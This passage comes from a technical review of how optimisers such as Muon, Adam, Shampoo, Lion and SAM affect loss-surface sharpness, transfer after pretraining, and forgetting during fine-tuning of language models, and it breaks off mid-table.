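Training does not always diverge when the learning rate exceeds 2/S. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that, for most ways of measuring step size, there is a bowl-shaped loss on which training above this limit converges from a sizeable set of starting points. In one example with two weights, training with a learning rate between 4/3 and 2 converges from about a third of the starting directions and diverges from others. Their theorems require a smooth measure of step size. Muon's measure, the largest singular value, is not smooth, so the results are suggestive for Muon but do not directly cover it.

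None of this determines how flat Muon's final weights are in the ordinary sense. For a single n-by-n weight matrix, the generalised sharpness can range from λmax to n times λmax, because a step whose largest singular value is 1 can have a squared length of up to n. Two networks, each with a single 100-by-100 weight matrix, could therefore have the same generalised sharpness but largest eigenvalues that differ by a factor of up to 100.

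### Curvature along the path

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, report what looks like direct evidence that Muon tends towards flatter regions. They trained a language model with 124 million weights on web text with Muon and with Adam, tuning the learning rate for each. Every 500 steps, they measured the curvature along the next update. Muon's loss falls faster, so they compared the runs at equal validation loss rather than at equal step counts.

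For an update Z, which the optimiser subtracts from the weights, the fall in the loss is approximately

⟨G, Z⟩ − ½‖Z‖² κ(Z; H)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, where ⟨G, Z⟩ multiplies matching entries of the gradient and the update and adds them up. The second is how much curvature reduces that gain, where κ(Z; H) is the directional sharpness along the update. The downhill gain and the length of the update were similar for both optimisers, but the directional sharpness was on average 1.76 times higher for Adam than for Muon. Muon's steps therefore lost less of their gain to curvature on average.

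Wang and colleagues trained a model with 9 million weights on artificial text and varied how uneven the word frequencies were. The ratio of Adam's directional sharpness to Muon's rose from 1.63 with the least uneven text to about 1.9 with the most uneven.

These measurements describe the path of training and do not show that Muon's final network is flatter. Directional sharpness depends on the direction of the step as well as on the weights, so the curvature can differ between an Adam step and a Muon step taken from the same weights.

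To explain their result, Wang and colleagues analyse a bowl-shaped loss, whose Hessian is the same everywhere. They compare Muon with gradient descent, which behaved much like Adam on such problems. Suppose a tenth of the directions have curvature 10, the rest have curvature 1, and the gradient is larger in the sharp directions. Muon moves equally far in every direction, so the average curvature along its path is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Gradient descent with the best step size overshoots in the sharp directions and then corrects. Over each pair of steps, half of its squared movement is in those directions, so its average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. This is almost three times higher than Muon's, but both methods approach the same minimum, so their end points are equally flat.

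*Spectral Allocation* (2026) gives some evidence that the same applies to real language models. It measures how far a network can usefully move along each singular direction of an update, which depends on the curvature in that direction. The overall profile of these distances was similar at the weights AdamW reached and those Muon reached. This suggests that the uneven curvature is mostly a property of the loss surface, and that the optimisers differ in how they move across it. The result does not rule out a difference in total curvature.

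Even if the pretraining loss has low curvature along Muon's pretraining steps, it may not be flat along the direction in which fine-tuning later moves the weights.

### Different solutions with the same flatness

The toy problem of Qu and colleagues, which is to find a matrix W with Wx = y, shows that optimisers can reach different solutions without any difference in flatness. The loss is ½‖Wx − y‖². If the weights start at zero and the step sizes shrink to zero but add up to infinity, the theorems give these end points:

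- sign descent, the stand-in for Adam: W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁, with the smallest possible largest entry;
- Muon: W = yxᵀ / ‖x‖₂², with the smallest possible largest singular value.

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of x, and ‖x‖₂ is its ordinary length. Both theorems leave out momentum, and the one for Muon assumes exact orthogonalisation instead of the usual approximation.

If x = (3, 4) and y = 1, W has two entries and must satisfy 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 1. The gradient is always a multiple of (3, 4). Sign descent keeps only the signs, so both weights rise equally from zero until 7w = 1, which gives (1/7, 1/7). Muon rescales the gradient to length one but keeps its direction, so the weights move along (3, 4) until they reach (0.12, 0.16).

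The Hessian of this loss is

H = [ 9, 12 ; 12, 16 ]

It contains only the input, so it is the same for every W. Its eigenvalues are 25 and 0.

| | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | (1/7, 1/7) | (0.12, 0.16) |
| Largest entry | 0.143 | 0.160 |
| Largest singular value | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | 25 | 25 |
| Hessian trace | 25 | 25 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the weight-scaled Hessian | 0.510 | 0.539 |
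| Output for the new input (1, 0) | 0.143 | 0.120 |

The two solutions give different outputs for the new input, so the choice of optimiser can affect what a network does on unfamiliar data without changing the flatness.

The weight-scaled Hessian, on which adaptive sharpness is based, does differ slightly, because it multiplies the same curvature by different weights. So a systematic difference in adaptive sharpness between optimisers can come entirely from the weight sizes they tend to produce. This is one possible source of the clusters that Čović and colleagues found.

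The example does not distinguish Muon from SGD, because plain gradient descent from zero would also reach (0.12, 0.16). In a deep network, unlike in this example, the Hessian depends on the weights, so a preference for smaller entries or smaller singular values could make a solution flatter or sharper, and the theorems do not predict which.

### Shampoo, Lion and the effect of weight decay

Measurements of other optimisers show even larger differences in sharpness. In *SASSHA*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Shampoo with SGD, AdaHessian, Sophia-H and their own optimiser, SASSHA, on a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Shampoo, like Muon, treats each weight matrix as a whole, but it rescales the gradient with matrices built from past gradients. AdaHessian and Sophia-H estimate the diagonal of the Hessian, and SASSHA adds a SAM-like step to a method of this kind.

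| Optimiser | Largest eigenvalue | Hessian trace | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASSHA | 107 | 1,870 | 72.1 |
| SGD | 265 | 7,290 | 69.3 |
| AdaHessian | 11,992 | 46,940 | 68.1 |
| Sophia-H | 22,797 | 68,150 | 67.8 |
| Shampoo | 436,374 | 6,823,340 | 64.1 |

Flatter solutions were more accurate at every step of this ranking, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. Shampoo's largest eigenvalue was more than 1,600 times SGD's. But none of these measures corrects for the scale of the weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in flatness is real.

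Lion is an exception to this pattern. It moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of an averaged gradient, so it is closely related to sign descent. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), Lion ended at the flattest points in all three comparisons, with an average largest eigenvalue between 0.6 and 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for SGD with momentum and Adam. This is a reason not to use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam when studying flatness.

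That paper also compares sharpness with the gap between training and test performance. When only batch size differed, the sharper networks had larger gaps. A 20-layer ResNet had a largest eigenvalue of 613 and a gap of 0.399 when trained with batches of 8,192, compared with 94 and 0.229 with batches of 32. This relationship did not hold across optimisers, mostly because of Lion. With Lion excluded, eight of the nine correlations had the expected sign. In a separate test of momentum, plain SGD ended at a much sharper point than the versions with momentum but had the smallest gap.

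Weight decay can affect flatness more than the optimiser's update rule does. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) compares eight optimisers on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. AdamW reached a very low trace and very low eigenvalues, but its test accuracy was about 4% lower than the other methods'. The other optimisers gave similar results when they also applied weight decay directly to the weights, so the flatness came from how weight decay was applied and not from Adam's rescaling.

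The learning rate also affects flatness. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a trade-off in full-batch gradient descent, where larger learning rates lead to flatter solutions with larger weights. A similar trade-off appeared with SGD, Shampoo and Muon. On a small set of handwritten digits, however, the sharpness of Shampoo's and Muon's solutions rose again at the largest learning rates, so raising the learning rate does not reliably give a flatter solution with Muon.

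O'Neill and colleagues found a lower Fisher trace after fine-tuning with Muon than with AdamW on every dataset they tried, which suggests that Muon reaches flatter points in this setting.

### Does the choice of optimiser determine the solution?

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, not only for their speed. They regard SAM, which is meant to improve generalisation, as an example. But they think research on flat minima has concentrated too much on test data of the same kind as the training data, and they are more interested in properties such as sparsity and resistance to forgetting.

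Pascanu and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that learn several tasks in sequence. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer learned three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels scrambled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and stopped training on each task when the test error was lowest. After the third task, Shampoo had the best average result across all three, which they attribute to less forgetting. The internal features of the network trained with Shampoo also occupied fewer directions.

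In another experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate. With Shampoo, it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs.

These results support the claim that optimisers affect more than speed, but Pascanu and colleagues did not measure flatness. In the tests by Shin and colleagues, Shampoo also produced by far the sharpest networks. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so together they do not show that sharper networks forget less, but they do make it risky to assume that an optimiser which forgets less has found a flatter solution. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

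Čović and colleagues found that, at a constant learning rate, switching between SGD and Muon changed adaptive sharpness by a factor of about 2.5. For SGD, switching between a constant and a falling rate, each with its own tuned settings, changed it by a factor of more than six. Pascanu and colleagues often write of the "learning algorithm" as well as the optimiser, and their position fits these results if that term includes the learning-rate schedule. But a statement such as "Muon finds flat minima" is incomplete unless it specifies the schedule, the weight decay and the measure of sharpness.

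The effect of the optimiser can also depend on the task, even for properties other than flatness. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon kept the stable rank of the weights higher than AdamW did in a small language model, meaning that the strength of each weight matrix was spread over more directions. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, AdamW kept the stable rank higher.

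## Do pretrained models with equal loss but different flatness transfer differently?

On artificial text, they do. In 2022, Liu and colleagues pretrained several networks to almost exactly the lowest possible loss and found that the flatter ones, those with a smaller Hessian trace, did better on later tasks. Their paper also linked transfer to the training method, with a theorem that SGD drifts towards a smaller trace. The experiments are good evidence that pretraining loss alone does not determine how well a network transfers, but much weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. Studies of natural text have given mixed results.

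### Text with a known lowest loss

Even a perfect language model cannot always predict which token belongs in a gap. If two tokens are equally likely, the best it can do is assign each a probability of 0.5, giving a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The average of this unavoidable loss over a body of text is called the text's entropy. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text, so when two models reach the same loss on it, we cannot tell how much either still has to learn.

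Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate:

| Source of the text | Lowest possible loss | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A random grammar, whose rules repeatedly expand a symbol into two others | 3.196 | Name the grammar symbol behind the first 32, 16 or 8 tokens (tasks A, B and C) |
| A hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states that each produce one token | 3.758 | Name the hidden state at position 6 or 10 |
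| OPT, a language model with 125 million weights, limited to 2,000 common tokens | 1.865 | Decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), or whether a film review is positive (SST-2) |

In pretraining, the networks learned to predict one hidden token in each sentence from the rest. Liu and colleagues used transformers with 2 to 730 million weights, except on the hidden Markov text, where they used LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time. They could generate as much text as they needed, so overfitting was not a factor.

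Most of their tests were linear probes, though they also fine-tuned some networks, so the results mainly concern the quality of frozen features. They did not test how much of a network's pretrained ability survives fine-tuning.

### Changing the model but not the loss

Liu and colleagues found three ways to produce networks with nearly the same loss and different transfer.

The simplest method was to keep training after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and accuracy on the later tasks kept rising. To compare this rise with flatness, they trained a transformer with 235 million weights on the grammar text and an LSTM with 67 million weights on the hidden Markov text, using SGD with a constant learning rate after a warm-up. After the loss had converged, the Hessian trace continued to fall while accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text (task C) and 4.0 points on the hidden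 Markov text (position 10).

Another way was to use a larger network, which at the same loss raised probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Among transformers trained on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

The last way was to damage the features on purpose. This "adversarial" training needs labelled examples of the later task. It fits a linear classifier to some of them, then changes the network's features so that the classifier does badly on the rest, while still training the network to fill gaps. The objective is

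pretraining loss − λ × (the classifier's loss on the remaining examples)

where λ sets how hard the training works against the later task. The table compares the result with ordinary AdamW training of the same 235-million-weight transformer.

| Network | Pretraining loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) | Task C (%) | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 | 55.7 | 8.01 |
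| Adversarial | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 | 50.2 | 19.34 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 | – | – |

The losses are from the comparison on tasks A and B. On task C, both trained networks had a loss of 3.20. The adversarial network had a trace 2.4 times that of the AdamW network, and did worse on task B than an ordinary network with only 9 million weights.

The lookup table is a hypothetical network whose features are the exact probabilities of every token. It has the lowest possible pretraining loss, yet a linear probe on its features did worse on task B than a probe on any of the normally trained transformers. A network can therefore have the best possible loss and still have features poorly suited to a later task. The lookup table has no actual weights, so it has no Hessian trace to compare with the transformers'.

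### A language of brackets

Liu and colleagues also proved that the flattest solution transfers, for one small artificial language. Each sentence has an even number T of brackets, half of them opening and half closing, in any order. One bracket is hidden, and the network must say which kind it is. In

( _ ) )

there are two opening and three closing brackets in view, so the hidden one must be an opening bracket. The later task uses random strings, which are usually unbalanced, and asks how many more closing than opening brackets they contain.

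The network is a very small transformer. An attention layer averages the tokens into one vector h, which has a slot for each position. The entry in a slot is positive for an opening bracket and negative for a closing one. Hidden ReLU units take h as input, and the output is a weighted sum of those units.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the pretraining task. One measures the surplus of closing brackets and the other the surplus of opening brackets, and each outputs zero when its surplus is negative. In the example, the first unit is on and the second is off. The same two units solve the later task. In another solution to the pretraining task, many hidden units have random weights, and the output weights are chosen so that the sum is correct for every pretraining sentence. These units respond to arbitrary mixtures of positions and aren't specifically related to counting.

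The random solution is sharper because its units work against each other. Write the network's output as f = Σ uᵢoᵢ, where oᵢ is the output of hidden unit i and uᵢ is its output weight. The pretraining task uses the squared error. When that error is zero, the Hessian trace is, up to a constant factor, the average squared length of the gradient of f. For one input, the units that are on contribute

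Σ (oᵢ² + uᵢ²‖h‖²) ≥ 2‖h‖ Σ |uᵢ|oᵢ ≥ 2‖h‖ |f|

The first step holds because p² + q² ≥ 2pq. The second holds because contributions with opposite signs cancel in f but not in the sum of their sizes. The correct output is 1 or −1, and the length of h is at least 1/√T, so the trace is at least 2/√T. If a network produces an output of 1 from contributions of 5 and −4 instead of a single contribution of 1, the sizes add up to 9, so its trace is at least nine times the minimum.

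The flattest solutions must satisfy both inequalities with equality, so their active units never oppose each other, and each unit responds equally strongly to every input that activates it. Liu and colleagues show that when T is at least 6, only units that give every position the same weight can do this. Such units count brackets, so all the flattest solutions work by counting.

Refitting the output weights is enough to transfer such a network. One string with more opening brackets and one with more closing brackets determine these weights completely. For strings of six brackets, ten random examples include both kinds about 97% of the time.

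The theorem describes the flattest solution but does not show that training would find it. The drift in the SGD theorem depends on gradient noise that persists at the minimum. In the bracket language, the hidden bracket can always be predicted with certainty, so a perfect network has zero loss and zero gradient on every sentence. The noise therefore disappears, and SGD stays at whichever perfect solution it reaches first.

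The result also depends on the hidden units having no biases. With six positions there are 240 possible pretraining inputs, so a network with biases can use 240 hidden units, each set to switch on for exactly one input. No two units are ever on together, so nothing cancels, and the trace can be as small as that of the counting network. None of these units switches on in the later task, so their features are useless there. Wen, Li and Ma's example with products of two numbers, from their study of SAM, depends on biases in the same way.

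### Was flatness the reason?

The adversarial experiment has the largest difference in trace, but it is the least informative about cause. Its objective was built to damage transfer, so poor transfer was expected. The damaged network was also sharper, but the objective may have changed many other properties of the features, and any of them would correlate with transfer just as the trace did. To find out whether flatness helps, Liu and colleagues would have had to change flatness and then measure transfer.

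This comparison is also weak evidence about the choice of optimiser, because no ordinary optimiser uses labelled examples from a later task to make features worse. The paper does not compare AdamW with SGD, or either with another standard method, so it does not support a claim that one of them transfers better because it finds flatter minima.

Size is a different kind of confounder, because larger networks differ from smaller ones in much more than their trace. Liu and colleagues partly answer this by treating every small network as a special case of a large one. For example, the two-weight network has trace a² + b² at its minima. Splitting it into two parallel paths, each with weights a/√2 and b/√2, doubles the number of weights but leaves the function and the trace unchanged. So a large network can always be at least as flat as a smaller one of the same kind. Because of layer normalisation,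 splitting a transformer this way preserves the trace for most weights but not all.

This makes the traces of networks of different sizes comparable, but it does not show that the lower trace produced the better features. A larger network could have a lower trace and learn better features for some other reason. Liu and colleagues did rule out one simple explanation, that a larger network gives the linear probe more dimensions to work with. When they reduced the features to 512 dimensions with a random projection, the results did not change.

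The paper's best evidence that flatness helps transfer comes from continued training, which keeps the architecture, data and loss the same and uses SGD, as in the theorem. But continued training has the smallest effect on the grammar task. Repeating the probe on a single network gave a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on that task, which does not include variation between pretraining runs. More training steps can also improve features in ways unrelated to flatness.

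Some of the fall in the transformer's trace may also come from the scale of its weights. Without weight decay, SGD tends to lengthen weights that feed into a normalisation layer, because each gradient step is perpendicular to them, and this growth lowers their curvature. The comparisons do not use adaptive sharpness or any other measure that corrects for scale.

The remaining comparisons used AdamW, which the SGD theorem does not cover. Larger AdamW networks may still have a lower trace, but the theorem does not explain why.

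Finally, most of the later tasks were close to the pretraining task. The grammar and hidden Markov tasks involve predicting the hidden variables that generated the text, and the text is of the same kind as in pretraining. Representing those variables already helps a network fill gaps. Only the OPT experiments tested on something else, real questions and film reviews, and they showed the smallest gain from size of the three. Fine-tuning in practice often involves a larger change of subject or style.

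### Does the effect appear on natural text?

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment on natural text, training several models to the same pretraining loss and measuring both the trace and new-task performance. Studies have produced conflicting results on the first half of the question, whether models with equal loss perform equally well.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion weights, pretrained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same pretraining loss performed the same on 12 downstream tasks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

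Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For a given pretraining dataset, the points fell close to a single curve. Changing the dataset moved the curve a lot, but it hardly moved with model size or training settings, which included a tenfold difference in learning rate, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay. If the theory of the learning rate carries over to AdamW, the tenfold difference should have changed the flatness considerably, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure it. They left out runs with plain Adam, which mostly failed to converge, so the study compares settings of AdamW rather than different optimisers.

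Even when results lie close to a single curve, models with equal pretraining loss can differ. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a transformer with a Mamba network (a design without attention). Both had about 420 million weights and a loss of 2.90 on the educational web text they were trained on. The average loss on benchmark questions was 4.04 for the transformer and 3.88 for Mamba, and on a set of easy science questions it was 5.73 for the transformer and 5.27 for Mamba. With two other pretraining datasets, the two models' averages were within 0.03 of each other.

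These results contradict Liu and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Neither study fine-tuned its models or trained probes on their features. Liu and colleagues also found that transfer differed most when the loss was close to its minimum. Models of natural text are probably still some way above their minimum loss, and in that range a small improvement in loss may matter more than any other property of the solution.

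Fine-tuning gives a different picture. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights on natural text, varied the weight decay, and then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks. The weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss was usually too low for the best result on the six reasoning tasks:

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best result after fine-tuning |
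|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

So a model with a slightly worse pretraining loss can perform better after fine-tuning. This supports Liu and colleagues' more modest claim that pretraining loss does not fully determine performance after fine-tuning, and does so at a much more realistic scale. But Han and colleagues explain the effect without flatness. They found that stronger weight decay made the classes in the features easier to separate with a linear classifier, regularised the attention matrices and reduced overfitting. It is also unclear whether weight decay would raise or lower the trace, because shrinking the weights that feed into a normalisation layer raises their curvature.

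*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports a partly similar gain from continued training in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. Grokking is a jump in test performance long after the training loss has levelled off. Li, Fan and Zhou examined ten checkpoints, grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value, and paired each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had settled, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned later.

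They attribute the delay to changes in how the model routes its inputs. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the routes for different texts became more similar after the loss had settled. Two features of the design weaken the parallel with Liu and colleagues. Training on other text continued throughout, so the model's overall loss was not fixed. The questions were also grouped by when the model began to answer them correctly, which by itself produces a sudden rise in each group's accuracy.

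The result closest to the flatness claim comes from small image networks. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) proposes choosing between checkpoints by their free energy, which is low when many settings of the weights near the checkpoint have a low loss. This resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea of a flat minimum as a large region. On two sets of small photographs, the free energy of the pretraining loss helped predict accuracy after fine-tuning and performance when learning from a few examples. However, free energy depends on both the level of the loss and the size of the region, so a correlation with it does not separate the effect of flatness from that of a better fit. The paper also acknowledges that it does not directly link free energy on the later task to accuracy on that task in theory.

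One model can get better results than another at equal loss for reasons other than flatness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, report such results for language models with up to 3 billion weights, and attribute them to the closeness of the minima for different kinds of text. Watts and colleagues instead tried to lower sharpness during pretraining and then measured how fine-tuning affected the model, which is the order a test of flatness needs.

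## Does flatter pretraining make a language model forget less when fine-tuned?

Flatter pretraining usually makes small language models forget less when fine-tuned. Watts and colleagues tried three ways of lowering sharpness during pretraining, and each produced models that forgot less for the same amount of new learning. Two of the three changed only AdamW's settings. Most of the evidence comes from models with 150 million weights or fewer, and one test on a model with about a billion weights gave a more mixed result.

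### Why curvature should affect forgetting

Let θ be the pretrained weights, L the pretraining loss and Δ the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If Δ is small, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The first term on the right is the loss before fine-tuning. The second is the slope of the loss multiplied by the movement. After long pretraining the gradient is small, so this term is small too. Dropping it leaves the rise in the pretraining loss, which is the forgetting:

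L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖² κ(Δ; H)

Here κ(Δ; H) is the directional sharpness along Δ. Forgetting therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and on how sharply the pretraining loss curves in that direction.

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2 and the curvature along the way is 0.1, the pretraining loss rises by ½ × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. At a flatter point with a curvature of 0.025, the same move raises it by only 0.05. But the rise grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far from the flatter point raises the loss by ½ × 16 × 0.025 = 0.2 again. A model with a quarter of the curvature can therefore move only twice as far for the same forgetting.

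The same calculation appeared earlier in research on networks that learn several tasks in a row. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the directional sharpness with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which gives an upper limit on forgetting of ½λmax‖Δ‖². Forgetting reaches this limit only if the weights move exactly along the direction of greatest curvature, which is unlikely in a network with many weights. If the direction were random, the average curvature along it would be the Hessian trace divided by the number of weights.

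The upper limit on forgetting can be very different from the expected forgetting for a random move. Of the two minima with 1,000 weights from earlier in the report, A has one curvature of 10 and 999 of zero, and B has 1,000 curvatures of 1. For a move of length 2, the upper limit is 20 at A and 2 at B, while the expected forgetting for a random move is 0.02 at A and 2 at B. In fine-tuning, the gradients of the new task set the direction of the move, so neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace predicts forgetting correctly in general.

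Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that learned two versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels scrambled differently. For each task they chose either "stable" settings (dropout, small batches and a large learning rate that later falls), which were meant to lead to wide minima, or "plastic" settings without these features.

| First task | Second task | Forgetting of the first task |
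|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 |

The settings for the first task mattered most, as one would expect if the curvature of the first task's loss determines how much the model forgets. But the experiment does not isolate curvature, because Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that wider minima also tended to have smaller weights, which puts the solutions to the two tasks closer together and shortens Δ.

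The formula concerns only retention, so it gives no reason to expect a flatter model to learn the new task better.

Fine-tuning changes the weights directly, so rescaling a network can also change how much it forgets at a given learning rate, as with the two-weight network earlier. A fair comparison therefore requires testing many fine-tuning learning rates for each network.

### Longer pretraining can make forgetting worse

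In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where a better pretrained model was worse after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. They took published versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, from many stages of its pretraining. They fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

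Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of science questions. Its scores were at the level of models pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

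The effect varied with the task and the model. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, but scores on a test of physical common sense got worse. They did not see overtraining in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the effect begins. They left this question open.

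These versions all came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They measured forgetting as the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on web text like that used in pretraining.

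Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When the changes to the weights were large enough, this growing damage eventually outweighed the improvement from extra pretraining, so perplexity after the change first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer.

Choosing the fine-tuning learning rate that gave the best new-task result helped in some cases. In models with 30 million weights, web-text perplexity after fine-tuning still eventually worsened on four of six datasets, and new-task perplexity worsened on two. A lower learning rate could delay this worsening, but the model would learn less.

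Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why sensitivity should grow. They study a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. With one pattern of strength s, the network has two weights and the loss (ab − s)². Suppose that after training, random noise with variance γ² disturbs each weight:

- Before the network has learned the pattern, a and b are both zero, and the expected loss after the noise is s² + γ⁴.
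- Afterwards, a and b are both √s, and the expected loss after the noise is 2γ²s + γ⁴.

Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss after noise of variance γ² only if s is greater than 2γ². With γ² = 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 1 cuts this loss from 1.01 to 0.21, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it from 0.02 to 0.03. Learning a pattern also raises the Hessian trace from 0 to 4s. On this account, long pretraining makes a model more fragile because the model keeps learning weaker and weaker patterns, each of which adds curvature.

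Rofin and colleagues attribute forgetting to the learning rate. They examined five language models with public checkpoints, estimating sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, used a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed steady until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the same point.

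The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues say they cannot technically claim causality. They also fine-tuned the checkpoints at the same learning rates and for the same number of steps, so the sharper checkpoints may have learned more as well as forgotten more. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that trains longer under a gradually falling learning rate learns weaker patterns and also takes more steps at low rates.

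### Pretraining with SAM

If sharpness causes the extra forgetting, lowering sharpness during pretraining should reduce it. Watts and colleagues, including several researchers from the overtraining study, tested this in more than 80 pretraining runs. Their models had 20, 60 or 150 million weights and trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text.

They first compared plain AdamW with SAM, which here passes its gradients to AdamW. They tuned the learning rate to minimise AdamW's pretraining loss and used the same rate for SAM, a choice that favoured AdamW.

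They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets: StarCoder (code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instruction following) and MusicPile (text about music). Every fine-tuning run used AdamW, so the models differed only in how they were pretrained. Each run lasted one pass through the data or 10 million tokens, whichever came first. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and compared the resulting learning-forgetting frontiers.

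In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 if the model was pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if it was pretrained with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. Perplexity on the pretraining data rose by about 65% with AdamW and 11% with SAM. SAM gave a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and pretraining loss on all five datasets. The gains were largest on StarCoder and MusicPile and smallest on Tülu-3, probably because Tülu-3's text is closer to the pretraining data.

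In a shorter version of the paper, Watts and colleagues add that the SAM models reached a lower fine-tuning loss on StarCoder than any AdamW model. The SAM models therefore also learned the new task better, which the forgetting formula does not predict.

SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. For the 60-million-weight models, the gap on StarCoder was much wider after 192 billion tokens than after 12 billion. When all models had trained on 800 tokens per weight, the gap was also wider for those with 60 and 150 million weights than for those with 20 million. Even the shortest runs used about 100 tokens per weight, well above the roughly 20 that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation. The results therefore provide little evidence about models with short pretraining, where SAM may make less difference.

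SAM's pretraining loss was usually similar to or slightly worse than AdamW's. Since overtrained models forget more, SAM models might have forgotten less only because they trained more slowly, which would be like stopping AdamW early. To check, Watts and colleagues compared models that had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. They chose a fine-tuning loss that every model could reach and, for each model, used the run that reached it with the least forgetting.

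SAM models still forgot less than AdamW models when compared at equal pretraining loss. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the AdamW models became more fragile as their pretraining loss fell towards 3.43, so further pretraining left them worse after fine-tuning. The SAM models kept improving over the same range. Slower pretraining progress therefore can't be the whole explanation for SAM's advantage, although two models with equal loss may have been trained on different amounts of text.

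### Changing only AdamW's settings

The other two interventions kept AdamW and either raised its peak learning rate or shortened its annealing period, which should hold sharpness down if the edge of stability applies. Watts and colleagues tested both ideas on models with 60 million weights and 192 billion tokens of pretraining:

| Setting | Best for pretraining loss | Best for the learning-forgetting frontier on StarCoder |
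|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003, the highest tried |
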